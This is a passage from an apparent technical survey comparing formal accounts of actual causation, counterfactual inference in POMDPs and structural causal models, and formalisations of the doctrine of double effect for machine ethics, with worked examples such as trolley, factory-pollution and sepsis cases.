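A POMDP of the kind Abel and colleagues use has no test for actual causes, and its expected rewards barely reflect an action's contribution to a harm that is expected anyway. If an agent runs the speaker factory and is certain that the medicine factory will discharge, it expects the village to lose its water whatever it does, so the harm gives it almost no reason to stay idle.

### Halpern's modified definition

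Halpern's 2015 definition keeps the but-for question but lets the test hold other facts fixed. A set of facts `X = x` is an actual cause of an outcome `φ` if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** `X = x` and `φ` are both true in the actual situation.
- **AC2:** There are other values `x'` for `X`, and a set of variables `W`, such that `φ` would be false if `X` had the values `x'` and every variable in `W` kept its actual value.
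- **AC3:** No smaller part of `X` meets the first two conditions.

If `W` is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. When `X` contains several facts, each fact is *part of a cause*. Halpern notes that in everyday speech, people often say "a cause" when they mean part of one.

The single equation `no_water := speakers ∨ medicines` is enough to represent duplication. Setting either `speakers` or `medicines` to false changes nothing, because the other is still true. Setting both to false restores the village's water. The cause is therefore the two factories' production taken together, and each factory's production is part of it.

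The same equation cannot handle preemption, because it doesn't record whose waste did the damage. The modeller has to add variables for that:

- `speaker_waste_cuts_supply := speakers`
- `medicine_waste_cuts_supply := medicines ∧ ¬speaker_waste_cuts_supply`
- `no_water := speaker_waste_cuts_supply ∨ medicine_waste_cuts_supply`

In the actual situation, `medicine_waste_cuts_supply` is false. If the test holds it at false and sets `speakers` to false, the village has water, so the speaker factory's production is a cause. Setting `medicines` to false would restore the water only if `speaker_waste_cuts_supply` were also false. That variable is actually true, and the definition allows the test to hold variables only at their actual values, so the medicine factory's production is not a cause.

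The definition also changes the result for the boat. When the crew throw the biggest person overboard, `sinks` is false. If the test keeps `sinks` false but removes the throw, the biggest person survives, so the throw caused the death.

Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 versions were more permissive because they allowed the test to set other variables to values they did not actually have, for example by supposing that the medicine factory had stayed idle. Without a further restriction, this would also have made the medicine factory a cause under preemption, so both versions needed an extra clause to exclude such cases. The 2015 version doesn't need this clause.

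### The NESS test in an action language

Under Wright's NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. "Necessary" here means that the set would not be sufficient without the condition, even if some other set would be.

Sarmiento and colleagues build the test into an *action language*, a formal language for describing how events change fluents. It resembles the event calculus of Berreby and colleagues, but in their language an automatic event can have alternative triggers. The pollution model has four events.

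| Event | Type | Condition | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce speakers | Action | None | There is speaker wastewater, and villagers have jobs |
| Produce medicines | Action | None | There is medicine wastewater, and patients have medicine |
| Discharge | Automatic | Speaker wastewater, or medicine wastewater while the treatment works is out of order | The lake is over the threshold |
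| Supply fails | Automatic | The lake is over the threshold | The village has no water |

To find the causes of a fact, the definition works backwards:

1. Find a smallest set of true facts that is sufficient for it.
2. For each fact in the set, find the event that made it true. The fact must have been false before the event and true ever since.
3. If that event was automatic, repeat the process for the condition that triggered it. Stop at actions and at facts that were true from the start.

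Under duplication, both factories start production at time 0, the discharge follows at time 1, and the supply fails at time 2. The failure traces back to the discharge. Either the speaker wastewater or the medicine wastewater together with the broken treatment works was sufficient for the discharge, and both conditions were met. Production at both factories therefore caused the harm, and so did the treatment works already being out of order.

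In the preemption case, the speaker factory starts at time 0 and the medicine factory at time 1. The speaker waste reaches the lake at time 1 and puts it over the threshold by time 2. The medicine waste causes a discharge at time 2, but the lake is already over the threshold, so this discharge doesn't make anything true that was false before. Tracing the causes back from the supply failure therefore leads only to the speaker factory.

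The modeller supplies general rules and the times of the actions, and the program derives whose waste cut off the supply. But the result depends on the size of the time step. If one step represented a whole day, the two factories would start at the same time point, and the medicine factory would become a cause.

Sarmiento and colleagues translate the definition into answer set programming. In this notation, `o(E,T)` means that event E occurs at time T, and `h(F,T)` means that F holds at time T. The basic rule is:

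`direct_ness(o(E,T), h(F,T+1)) :- initiated(E,F,T).`

An event is a direct cause of a fluent if it *initiated* the fluent, which requires the fluent to have been false beforehand. Other rules preserve this relation while the fluent stays true and extend it through chains of automatic events. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that the program is *sound* (everything it derives is a cause under their definition) and *complete* (it derives every such cause). These proofs establish that the program matches the definition, but they can't establish that the definition is a good account of causation.

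### The dispute over impossible worlds

Beckers (2020) points out in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that definitions in the Halpern–Pearl family all test whether the outcome would depend on the supposed cause after an intervention on other variables. They differ in which interventions they allow.

Sarmiento and colleagues object that such interventions can create worlds that break the model's own laws. In the preemption test, the speaker factory is idle and the medicine factory pours untreated waste into the lake, yet the village still has water. In the boat test, an overloaded boat stays afloat with everyone on board.

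Sarmiento and colleagues also object that deciding which interventions to allow is a policy choice. Wright divides a legal inquiry into three stages: deciding whether the conduct was wrongful, whether it contributed to the harm, and whether other causes reduce or remove liability. He regards only the second as purely factual. Sarmiento and colleagues want a machine's causal reasoning to be factual in the same way, with policy left to its ethical rules.

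Halpern has acknowledged the problem of impossible worlds. In a 2018 talk that Sarmiento and colleagues quote, he said of holding fixed that Billy's rock misses the bottle, "I am sort of violating the way the world works", but added that he seemed to need this to get the right results and had tried many other definitions. In the 2015 paper, he writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

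The 2015 definition leaves less room for policy choices, because its test can only hold facts fixed as they actually were. The modeller still chooses the variables, and Halpern (2014) defends this freedom in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*. He takes examples where the Halpern–Pearl definition seems to give the wrong answer and shows that each description fits two stories, with different intuitions about the cause. Adding variables separates the stories, and the definition then gives the intuitive answer for each. The pollution cases fit this pattern, since `no_water := speakers ∨ medicines` is true of both.

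Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, reply that such variables seem to "hardcode" the answer. The equation for `medicine_waste_cuts_supply` does seem to do this, because it stipulates that the medicine waste has no effect once the speaker waste has cut off the supply. Liu and Belle add that it is unclear how many variables a modeller would need if each competing cause were a series of actions and the two series overlapped. An action language has an advantage here because it already records the order of events.

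Besides extra variables, Halpern has proposed adding a theory of what is normal or expected. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concludes that causation must involve more than structural equations. Adding this theory makes the policy objection harder to answer, because what counts as normal can depend on social rules, as it does in McGrath's account of omissions.

Beckers argues that three earlier attempts to formalise the NESS test were all incorrect. Another problem is that the test doesn't require a cause to make a difference to the outcome. Suppose a switch sends the trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main track before the five. Under Sarmiento and colleagues' definition, throwing the switch is a cause of the deaths because it puts the trolley on the side track, which leads to the crash. But the five would have died at the same place if nobody had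 touched the switch.

In earlier work with Joost Vennekens, Beckers proposed a definition that excludes this case. It is equivalent to adding a second requirement to the NESS test: the supposed cause must have an alternative that would not have been a NESS cause of the outcome. Leaving the switch alone would also have led to the crash, so throwing it is not a cause. But the requirement also rules out the speaker factory as a cause under preemption. If that factory had stayed idle, its idleness would have been a necessary part of how the medicine waste cut off the supply, and therefore a NESS cause too. Beckers's 2020 definition weakens the requirement to avoid this result.

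Wright distrusts structural equations, and Pearl thinks that logical necessity and sufficiency cannot express the idea behind NESS. Beckers thinks the two agree on more than this suggests. Both want sufficiency to follow the direction of causal laws, and Beckers shows how to write the NESS test in structural equations without Halpern's interventions. The two approaches also often give the same results. Halpern's 2008 paper gives conditions under which a NESS-based definition is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl one, and those conditions hold in every example that Halpern and Pearl had considered. In the pollution cases, the choice of approach affects the answer less than it affects how much of the answer the modeller has to supply.

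### Causes in the situation calculus

The *situation calculus* is another logic of action, in which a situation is a history of the actions performed so far. Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski used it in 2018 to define actual cause, and later researchers have extended their definition. As Liu and Belle restate it, the direct cause of an outcome is the action that made it true and after which it stayed true. Earlier actions are also causes if they made the direct cause possible or gave it that effect, and so are actions that did the same for those earlier actions.

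The chain of causes can go back a long way. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) applies a later version of the definition to a nuclear reactor whose cooling system fails, is repaired and fails again. The second failure is the direct cause of the system being down. The repair is an indirect cause, because a system that is already down cannot fail. The first failure is also an indirect cause, because without it there would have been nothing to repair. A machine that blamed everyone who directly or indirectly caused an outcome would therefore blame the engineer who repaired the system.

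Batusov and Soutchanski's definition handles preemption, since the speaker factory's production first makes the loss of water inevitable. But it assumes that actions happen one at a time, so it cannot represent duplication. Sarmiento and colleagues also criticise it for counting conditions that no longer matter. In their example, three switches are connected in parallel, and closing any of them, along with the power source, electrocutes someone. Switch 1 is closed at the start. One agent opens it as another closes switch 2, and later two more agents close switch 3 and the power source together. Batusov and Soutchanski's definition counts the initial position of switch 1 as a cause, although that switch was open when the current flowed. The NESS definition counts the closing of switches 2 and 3 and of the power source.

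Liu and Belle wanted a simpler definition based on counterfactuals. They remove actions from the start of the history, skip any later actions that are no longer possible, and check whether the outcome still happens. The cause is the shortest opening part of the history that prevents the outcome when removed and is followed by the outcome staying true when kept. If checking what holds after a sequence of actions took one step, finding the cause in a history of n actions would take on the order of n log n steps.

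This simplicity makes the definition less precise. If a robot picks up block C and then block D, both actions together are the cause of its holding at least one block, even though it was already holding C after the first. Liu and Belle accept that their definition ignores the order of competing causes. It can also include part of an irrelevant action sequence. Suppose the robot breaks C by dropping it, then picks up D, makes it brittle by cooling it and drops it too. Picking up D is part of the cause of at least one block being broken, because the robot could not later break D without picking it up.

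The table applies each definition to the pollution cases. The two situation-calculus rows treat the loss of water as a direct effect of production.

| Definition | Speaker factory starts first | Both start together |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither factory | Neither factory |
| Halpern, 2015 | Speaker factory, if the model includes the extra variables | Both factories jointly |
| Sarmiento and colleagues | Speaker factory | Both factories, and the broken treatment works |
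| Batusov and Soutchanski | Speaker factory | Cannot represent the case |
| Liu and Belle | Both factories jointly | Cannot represent the case |

All these definitions assume that each action has a known result. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, drop that assumption. They describe a robot that sends a message from location 0 and then moves to locations 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Moving to location 1 or 2 may make the robot vulnerable. An observer knows what the robot did and that it ended up vulnerable, but not where it became vulnerable.

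An action *certainly causes* the outcome if it is a cause in every possible history that ends with the robot vulnerable, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause in at least one. Moving to location 1 is a certain cause, because it either made the robot vulnerable or allowed it to reach location 2, where it became vulnerable. Moving to location 2 is only a possible cause. Sending the message and moving to location 3 are neither. The definitions don't use probabilities, so a possible cause may be likely or very unlikely.

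Listing every history becomes impractical because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of uncertain actions. Khan and colleagues instead rewrite a question about the end of a history as an equivalent question about the situation one action earlier, and repeat this until they reach the start.

The 2026 reactor paper adds gradual change. In its main example, the core's temperature rises 35 degrees a second if a pipe has ruptured, 55 if the cooling system has failed and 100 if both have happened. The outcome to explain is the core reaching 1,000 degrees.

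| Time in seconds | Event | Core temperature | Rise per second from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 | The cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | Someone measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 | Someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 | 55 |

The core passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The last event before that was the measurement, which had no effect on the temperature. Khan and colleagues therefore look for the *primary cause*, the action that created the conditions under which the core passed the limit. Here it is the failure of the cooling system, because both faults were present from then on.

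The cooling failure is the primary cause because it came second, not because it was more important. By 26 seconds, the core would have reached only 685 degrees without the cooling failure and 555 without the rupture, so the outcome depended on both. Someone who sabotaged the pipe would not be responsible for the primary cause, and the paper leaves indirect causes for later work.

When change is gradual, a preempted cause can also come before the actual one. Suppose nobody repairs the pipe until 40 seconds. The rupture alone would then have heated the core to 1,000 degrees by 35 seconds, so the cooling failure is no longer a but-for cause. Khan and colleagues replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing, and repeat this for each action that becomes the new primary cause until there are none left. They prove that the outcome then disappears or the remaining history becomes impossible,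 provided nothing was already heating the core at the start. They point out that this doesn't prove their definition is correct, because a definition that always chose the last real action in the history would pass the same test.

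## Can each formalism say what would have happened otherwise?

A doctor choosing between two treatments needs to know what is likely to follow from each. If the patient dies, a court may need to know whether the other treatment would have saved her. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call the doctor's question forward-looking and the court's retrospective. Planning requires answers to forward-looking questions, while blame usually depends on retrospective ones. The court also knows that this patient died under this treatment, which may reveal something about her that the doctor could not have known.

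Judea Pearl puts the two questions on different rungs of a "ladder of causation". *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) explains that knowing how often each treatment works is not generally enough to answer the retrospective question. A trial can measure how many patients each treatment saves, but it cannot show what both treatments would have done for the same patient on the same occasion. This gap matters only when outcomes involve chance, so it affects POMDPs but not the event calculus or HERA.

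### A tree of simulations

In their 2018 paper, Berreby and colleagues answer retrospective questions by generating alternative histories. In their example, Paul finds a wrecked car with an injured driver. He gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. Without first aid, the driver would have died, and Paul could call for help only after the first two steps. If he had not called, the driver would have recovered only partly, but Paul could then have helped with muscle rehabilitation, which would have completed the recovery.

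| Simulation | Choices reversed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | None (the actual history) | First aid, safety, call, full recovery |
| s1 | Time 1 | No first aid |
| s2 | Time 2 | First aid, but Paul does not take the driver to safety |
| s3 | Time 3 | First aid, safety, no call, partial recovery, no rehabilitation |
| s35 | Times 3 and 5 | First aid, safety, no call, partial recovery, rehabilitation, full recovery |

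For each choice, the program copies the actual history and reverses only that choice in the copy. Paul's other actions stay in the copy if they are still possible, but he takes no new ones, which is why s3 contains no rehabilitation. The program then reverses the choices that arise in the copies until it has covered every combination. The tree can grow quickly, since ten independent choices would produce 1,024 histories.

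Berreby and colleagues use the tree to define four properties of a causal relation between a choice φ and an outcome ψ. The table below simplifies their notation. `S(φ)` is the set of histories that match the actual one until the time of the choice and then contain φ, and `S(¬φ)` is the set of histories that match until then but do not contain φ. `O(ψ)` is the set of histories in which ψ occurs from the time of the choice on, and `O(¬ψ)` is the set in which it does not. `ov(φ)` is the copy that reverses φ alone.

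| Property | Meaning | Condition | Usual effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | Without φ, and with all else equal, ψ would not have occurred | `ov(φ) ∈ O(¬ψ)` | Raises it |
| Cruciality | No history without φ contains ψ | `S(¬φ) ∩ O(ψ) = ∅` | Raises it |
| Extrinsic necessity | Every history without φ contains ψ | `S(¬φ) ∩ O(¬ψ) = ∅` | Lowers it |
| Elicited necessity | Every history with φ contains ψ | `S(φ) ∩ O(¬ψ) = ∅` | Raises it |

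Paul's call is counterfactually valid as a cause of the full recovery, because the driver does not fully recover in s3, where Paul does not call. The call is not crucial, because the driver fully recovers without it in s35. The recovery was not extrinsically necessary, since it does not happen in s3, but the call made it unavoidable, because the driver fully recovers in s0, the only history that contains the call.

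Counterfactual validity is the but-for test, applied only to pairs of events that the causal rules have already connected. If a harm is overdetermined, a choice that caused it fails the test but still counts as a cause. The result also depends on a rule that agents take no new actions in the counterfactual scenario. This excludes the possibility that Paul would have turned to rehabilitation after failing to call, in which case the driver would have recovered fully anyway. Berreby and colleagues chose this rule as a simplification, because philosophers have struggled to define which possible world is "nearest" to the actual one.

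A crucial choice is always counterfactually valid, because if the outcome occurs in no history without the choice, it doesn't occur in the copy that reverses the choice. A valid choice rules out extrinsic necessity, because at least one history without the choice lacks the outcome. This leaves four of the eight combinations of these three properties: crucial and valid, valid only, extrinsically necessary only, and none of the three.

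Elicited necessity is about histories that contain the choice, so it can be present or absent in each case. A cook who lights an oven and leaves makes the fire unavoidable if the cook knows that nobody else can get into the kitchen, but not if the cook expects the next baker to turn the oven off. Berreby and colleagues consider responsibility strongest when the outcome was avoidable before the choice and unavoidable after it. They use this combination to express Emiliano Lorini and colleagues' definition of active responsibility.

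For the reverse combination, suppose a patient will certainly die of a disease. A doctor gives her a drug that cures the disease but will kill her unless a nurse later gives an antidote, and the nurse forgets. The drug caused her death, but she could not have survived without it. Berreby and colleagues leave responsibility in such cases open to debate.

They also say only that the properties tend to raise or lower responsibility. A driver who hits a jaywalker on a busy highway may deserve less blame if the next car would have hit the jaywalker anyway. But a mob member who commits a murder can't escape condemnation by pointing out that another member would have done it.

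In the trolley scenario, throwing the switch is crucial to the crash into the two people on the side track and makes it unavoidable. Leaving the switch alone does not make the crash into the five unavoidable, because the agent could still have pushed the person off the bridge.

### Interventions in HERA

HERA needs neither a tree nor a record of what happened, because each option has exactly one outcome. The same calculation therefore gives both what will happen if the bystander throws the switch and what would have happened if the bystander had thrown it.

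The interventions that Lindner and colleagues use to find but-for causes can also change a variable in the middle of a causal chain. In the lying dilemma, setting `motivated` to false while leaving `lie` true makes `exercises` and `healthy` false too. The lie would therefore have done Mr Smith no good if it had failed to motivate him. Berreby and colleagues' tree cannot test this kind of link directly because it reverses only actions and omissions.

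However, HERA cannot be used to infer anything from the actual outcome. If Mr Smith believed the lie and still refused to exercise, his refusal would contradict the model. A structural causal model (SCM) could include an outside variable for his stubbornness, whose value could be inferred from his refusal. POMDPs need the same kind of variable before they can be used to work out what would have happened otherwise.

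### Turning a POMDP into a causal model

A POMDP's transition probabilities do not determine which state would have followed if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*).

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, show that any POMDP can be rewritten as an SCM. A deterministic function replaces each probability distribution:

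`S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)`

Here `U_t` is a noise variable that contains everything affecting the next state apart from the current state and the action. A retrospective question then takes three steps:

1. **Infer the noise.** Use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the noise variables and any hidden states.
2. **Change the action.** Replace the action that the agent took with the alternative.
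3. **Replay.** Run the functions again with the updated noise.

Buesing and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who chose between two job offers and took the one with the higher salary despite an awkward interview. She has since learned a lot about her employer and heard about the other company from a friend, so she can use this information to judge how the other job would have gone in the circumstances she actually faced. Buesing and colleagues wanted to help an agent learn better policies from past experience, but the same steps can be used to assess blame.

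In the trolley MDP, the switch jams one time in ten. The bystander waited, so five people died. Waiting sends the trolley down the main track whether or not the switch would have jammed, so the deaths are not evidence of whether it would have. The probability that throwing the switch would have diverted the trolley is therefore still 0.9.

*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes a legal case in which past events are more informative. An insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's breast scans, and she later dies of cancer. The court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the scans had gone ahead. The stage of her cancer at each point is a hidden state.

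Haugh and Singal compare two versions of the case. In one, nobody detects the cancer before the patient dies. In the other, doctors find invasive cancer and treat it, but she dies in the next period anyway. In their model, the chance of dying in one period is about 15% with undiagnosed invasive cancer and about 1% with treatment. Her death despite treatment therefore suggests an unusually aggressive cancer, so earlier scans would have been less likely to save her. A calculation using only average survival rates would miss this difference.

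### One patient, three answers

A serious problem with the conversion is that many SCMs fit the same POMDP. Suppose treatments A and B each save half of all patients, and a patient dies under A. Each model below divides patients into types by how they would respond to the two treatments.

| How A and B share noise | Saved by both | Saved by A only | Saved by B only | Saved by neither | Probability that B would have saved her |
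|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise, same effect | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Independent noise | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1/2 |
| Same noise, opposite effect | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |

The last column excludes the types that A would have saved and gives the share of the remaining patients that B would have saved. In the model with independent noise, half of all patients die under A, and B would have saved half of those.

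All three models predict that A and B each save 50% of patients. A larger trial could not distinguish between the models, because each patient receives only one treatment and the models make the same predictions about its outcome. The data therefore do not determine what would have happened under the other treatment, a problem called *non-identifiability*. This matters to a court deciding whether the choice of A caused this patient's death, but not to a doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient, since A and B are equally good under every model.

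A modeller could add the patient's type to the hidden state so that the model implied the counterfactual, but would have to choose the proportions of the types without evidence. In Abel and colleagues' Cake or Death, by contrast, the hidden state determines what each action would have earned. An agent that kills three people and sees a reward of 0 can infer that baking a cake was right and would have earned 1.

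### Gumbel-max models

Oberst and Sontag deal with non-identifiability by adding an assumption called *counterfactual stability*. Suppose outcome `i` occurred. Let `p_i` and `p_j` be the probabilities of outcomes `i` and `j` under the actual action, and `p'_i` and `p'_j` their probabilities under the alternative. Stability requires that if

`p'_i / p_i ≥ p'_j / p_j`

then `j` would not have occurred under the alternative. In other words, the outcome can change from `i` to `j` only if the alternative action makes `j` more likely relative to `i`.

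The assumption excludes some odd results. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome that occurs has a 25% chance under both the actual action and the alternative. A second outcome's chance falls from 30% to 25% under the alternative. Some SCMs that fit these numbers imply that the second outcome would have occurred under the alternative, even though the alternative made it less likely.

A *Gumbel-max model* is one kind of SCM that satisfies stability. It draws a random number `g_j` for each possible outcome, and the outcome that occurs is the one with the highest value of

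`log P(j | s, a) + g_j`

The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each outcome occurs with the right probability. To work out what would have happened under another action, the program infers which random numbers could have produced the actual outcome, then keeps those numbers and substitutes the other action's probabilities.

The outcome probabilities are the same under A and B, so for the patient who died under A, the same outcome has the highest value under B and she would have died then too. This result corresponds to the first row of the table. If B saved 60% of patients instead, stability would imply that B saves everyone A saves, plus another 10 in every 100. Those 10 are among the 50 who die under A, so the probability that B would have saved this patient would be 0.2.

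The data alone allow any probability from 0.2 to 1 that the other treatment would have saved a patient who died. When there are only two outcomes, assuming stability always gives the lowest probability the data allow. A machine that used this assumption to assign blame would therefore favour the doctor as far as the data permitted. Nothing in the trial supports this choice, and Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test such assumptions.

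### Objections to stability

Stability can also allow results that it seems designed to exclude. Haugh and Singal imagine a treatment with three possible outcomes.

| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| With treatment | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Suppose a patient went without treatment and had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. Stability still allows the "bad" outcome under treatment, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but leaves that of "bad" unchanged. A Gumbel-max model gives the "bad" outcome under treatment a probability of about 6% for this patient.

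Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, prefer an assumption that uses such knowledge. Their *counterfactual ordering* ranks treatments and outcomes, and rules out a better treatment giving anyone a worse outcome. This would exclude the 6%, but someone has to know the ranking, and Vlontzos and colleagues don't claim that the assumption suits every subject.

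Even where stability is a reasonable assumption, the Gumbel-max model is not the only one that satisfies it. Oberst and Sontag left open whether other models do, and Haugh and Singal showed that some do. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that Gumbel-max is the only possible model under a further assumption from choice theory, that each option's value has a random part and the option with the highest total is chosen. This may be a natural way to describe a language model choosing its next word, but it is less clear why a disease should work this way.

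Lorberbom and colleagues instead choose the SCM that performs best on a task, such as estimating the difference between two treatments with little random error. This makes sense for estimating the average effect, which is the same in every model that fits the data. But good performance on that task is no reason to think the chosen model is right about an individual patient.

Errors in the underlying POMDP can also make its counterfactuals misleading. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, using a model that omitted blood glucose. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under a computer's treatment policy. In one of these cases, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag propose using such counterfactuals to find cases for doctors to review,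 and reviewing this one exposed a flaw in the policy. It would be dangerous to use the same output to judge the original doctors.

### Reporting a range

A program can calculate the highest and lowest answers among all the SCMs that fit, instead of choosing one. For the patient who died under A, these are 1 and 0, so the program would have to report that it cannot determine whether B would have saved her.

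Ranges this wide make it hard to say anything about a long sequence of actions. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) narrow them in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* by assuming stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under monotonicity, an outcome that occurred cannot become less likely in the counterfactual case, and one that could have occurred but didn't cannot become more likely. Gumbel-max models can violate this property. In one small example, an outcome has a 60% chance under the alternative action, and a Gumbel-max model raises this to 65% after the outcome fails to occur under the actual action.

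Lally and colleagues derived formulas for the bounds, which made their method 4 to 251 times faster than Gumbel-max in five test environments. They then looked for the policy with the best worst case. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, that policy's average worst-case value was 1,660, compared with −85 for the Gumbel-max policy. These worst cases cover only SCMs that satisfy both assumptions. Under those assumptions, the probability that B would have saved the patient is again exactly 0, so someone still has to decide whether stability is reasonable. A user can remove either assumption and accept wider bounds.

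In practice, the transition probabilities are also estimates. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the bounds to cover the uncertainty in these estimates. In one grid world, they estimated the value of a good policy, whose true value was 333, from paths that a worse policy had produced.

| Information about the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
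|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data bring the bounds closer to those in the last row, but no amount of data can close the gap between the upper and lower bounds, because the correct SCM is still unknown.

The 2026 method also finds the fewest actions an agent would have had to change to guarantee a given expected result across the whole range. Lally and colleagues describe this as a counterpart to Halpern's actual causes for when the true SCM is unknown. In one example, an agent walks into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most of the possible paths, but it would have had to change two to reach the goal on more than 60% of them. Gumbel-max models often underestimated this number, which could lead an investigator to blame a single decision when correcting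 it would not have been enough.

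## How does each formalism tell an intended means from a side effect?

One bystander throws the switch to save the five people on the main track, and another throws it because the person on the side track is an enemy. The events, causes and counterfactuals are the same for both, but the principle of double effect permits only the first bystander's action. The formalisms differ in where they get the agent's intention and how they test whether a harm is a means.

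### HERA's five conditions

Lindner and colleagues write the principle as five conditions on an action `a`. In the formulas, `c` and `d` are consequences, `u` is utility and `I c` means that the agent intends `c`.

1. The action is good or neutral: `u(a) ≥ 0`.
2. The agent intends nothing bad: for every `c`, `I c → u(c) ≥ 0`.
3. The agent intends something good: for some `c`, `I c ∧ u(c) > 0`.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: there are no `c` and `d` such that `u(c) < 0`, `u(d) > 0` and `c` is a but-for cause of `d`.
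5. The good outweighs the bad: the consequences that `a` causes have a total utility above zero.

| Condition | Throwing the switch | Throwing the biggest person off the boat | Lying to Mr Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action good or neutral | Yes (0) | Yes (0) | Yes (0) |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Something good intended | Yes (the five live) | Yes (the three live) | Yes (he is healthy) |
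| 4. Nothing bad as a means | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Total above zero | Yes (−1 + 5 = +4) | Yes (+3) | Yes (−1 + 5 = +4) |
| Verdict | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The lie fails the fourth condition. If the program sets `false_belief` to false, Mr Smith loses his motivation, doesn't exercise and stays unhealthy, so the false belief is a but-for cause of his health. In the trolley model, setting `one_dies` to false leaves the five alive, so the death is a side effect.

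Many readers will reject the verdict on the boat, since the crew kill someone to lighten it. The fourth condition concerns whether the death caused the rescue, and under the but-for test it did not. If the program sets `biggest_dies` to false and leaves `throw` true, the boat stays afloat and the three survive. The crew need only get the person off the boat. Lindner and colleagues defend the verdict by arguing that, under the same test, the throw did not cause the death. The fourth condition does not depend on that, so the throw would pass even if the biggest person had been certain to survive the sinking.

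This reasoning can also excuse pushing the onlooker off the bridge. Suppose a modeller writes `hit := push`, `one_dies := hit` and `five_die := ¬hit`. Removing the death still leaves the trolley stopped, so the program classifies the death as a side effect and permits the push. If the modeller writes `five_die := ¬one_dies` instead, the program forbids the push. A model like the first could also excuse Foot's cave explorers, who wanted only to blow the fat man to pieces, not to kill him.

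The program takes the intentions from the modeller's list and doesn't infer any. To represent the bystander with an enemy, the modeller would add `one_dies` to the list, and the second condition would then forbid throwing the switch. The model can't determine which list is true of a particular bystander.

### A test on the causal trace

The 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues has no list of intentions. Since it counts any means as intended, one test covers both conditions. An agent can reach a good result by causing a desirable event or preventing an undesirable one, and can do harm in the two opposite ways. This gives four rules, one of which, slightly simplified, is:

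`impermissible(A) :- consequence(A,E1), prevents(E1,E2), undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).`

The rule forbids an action if it causes a bad event that prevents another bad event. An event is bad if it ends something to which a person has a right, such as being alive. The push causes a crash into the onlooker, which prevents the crash into the five, so the rule forbids the push. The crash on the side track prevents nothing, so the rule does not forbid throwing the switch.

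Because the test compares events, and a single crash both kills the onlooker and stops the train, the two effects are harder to separate. A modeller could still divide the crash into an impact that stops the train and a death that follows. The program would then permit the push, because the event that stops the train would not be the one that ends a life, unless the modeller also listed a right not to be hit.

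The program cannot distinguish the two bystanders, since they produce the same causal trace. It also shares a fault with HERA, in that both check for any harm that leads to any benefit, whether or not the agent wanted the benefit. Suppose the person on the side track is an organ donor whose death saves a patient. Because the death causes a benefit, both programs would forbid throwing the switch, even for a bystander who intended only to save the five.

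### Belief, intention and obligation as operators

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, a logic that adds operators to the event calculus for what agents know, believe, desire, intend and ought to do. For example, `I(a,t,φ)` means that at time `t`, agent `a` intends `φ` to be true.

These operators are needed because ordinary logic lets a program replace one name with another for the same thing. Suppose a detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer, but not that Moe owns the knife. A program using ordinary logic would wrongly conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. Intentions raise the same difficulty. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man intended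 to kill his uncle but not to kill the pedestrian.

Their version of double effect has these clauses:

- **F1:** The action is not forbidden.
- **F2:** Its net utility over a chosen period exceeds a threshold.
- **F3:** The agent intends at least one good effect, and the program cannot prove that the agent intends a bad one.
- **F4:** No bad effect is a means to a good one.

A fifth clause requires that the agent would rather not be in the situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave it out of the formal version because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

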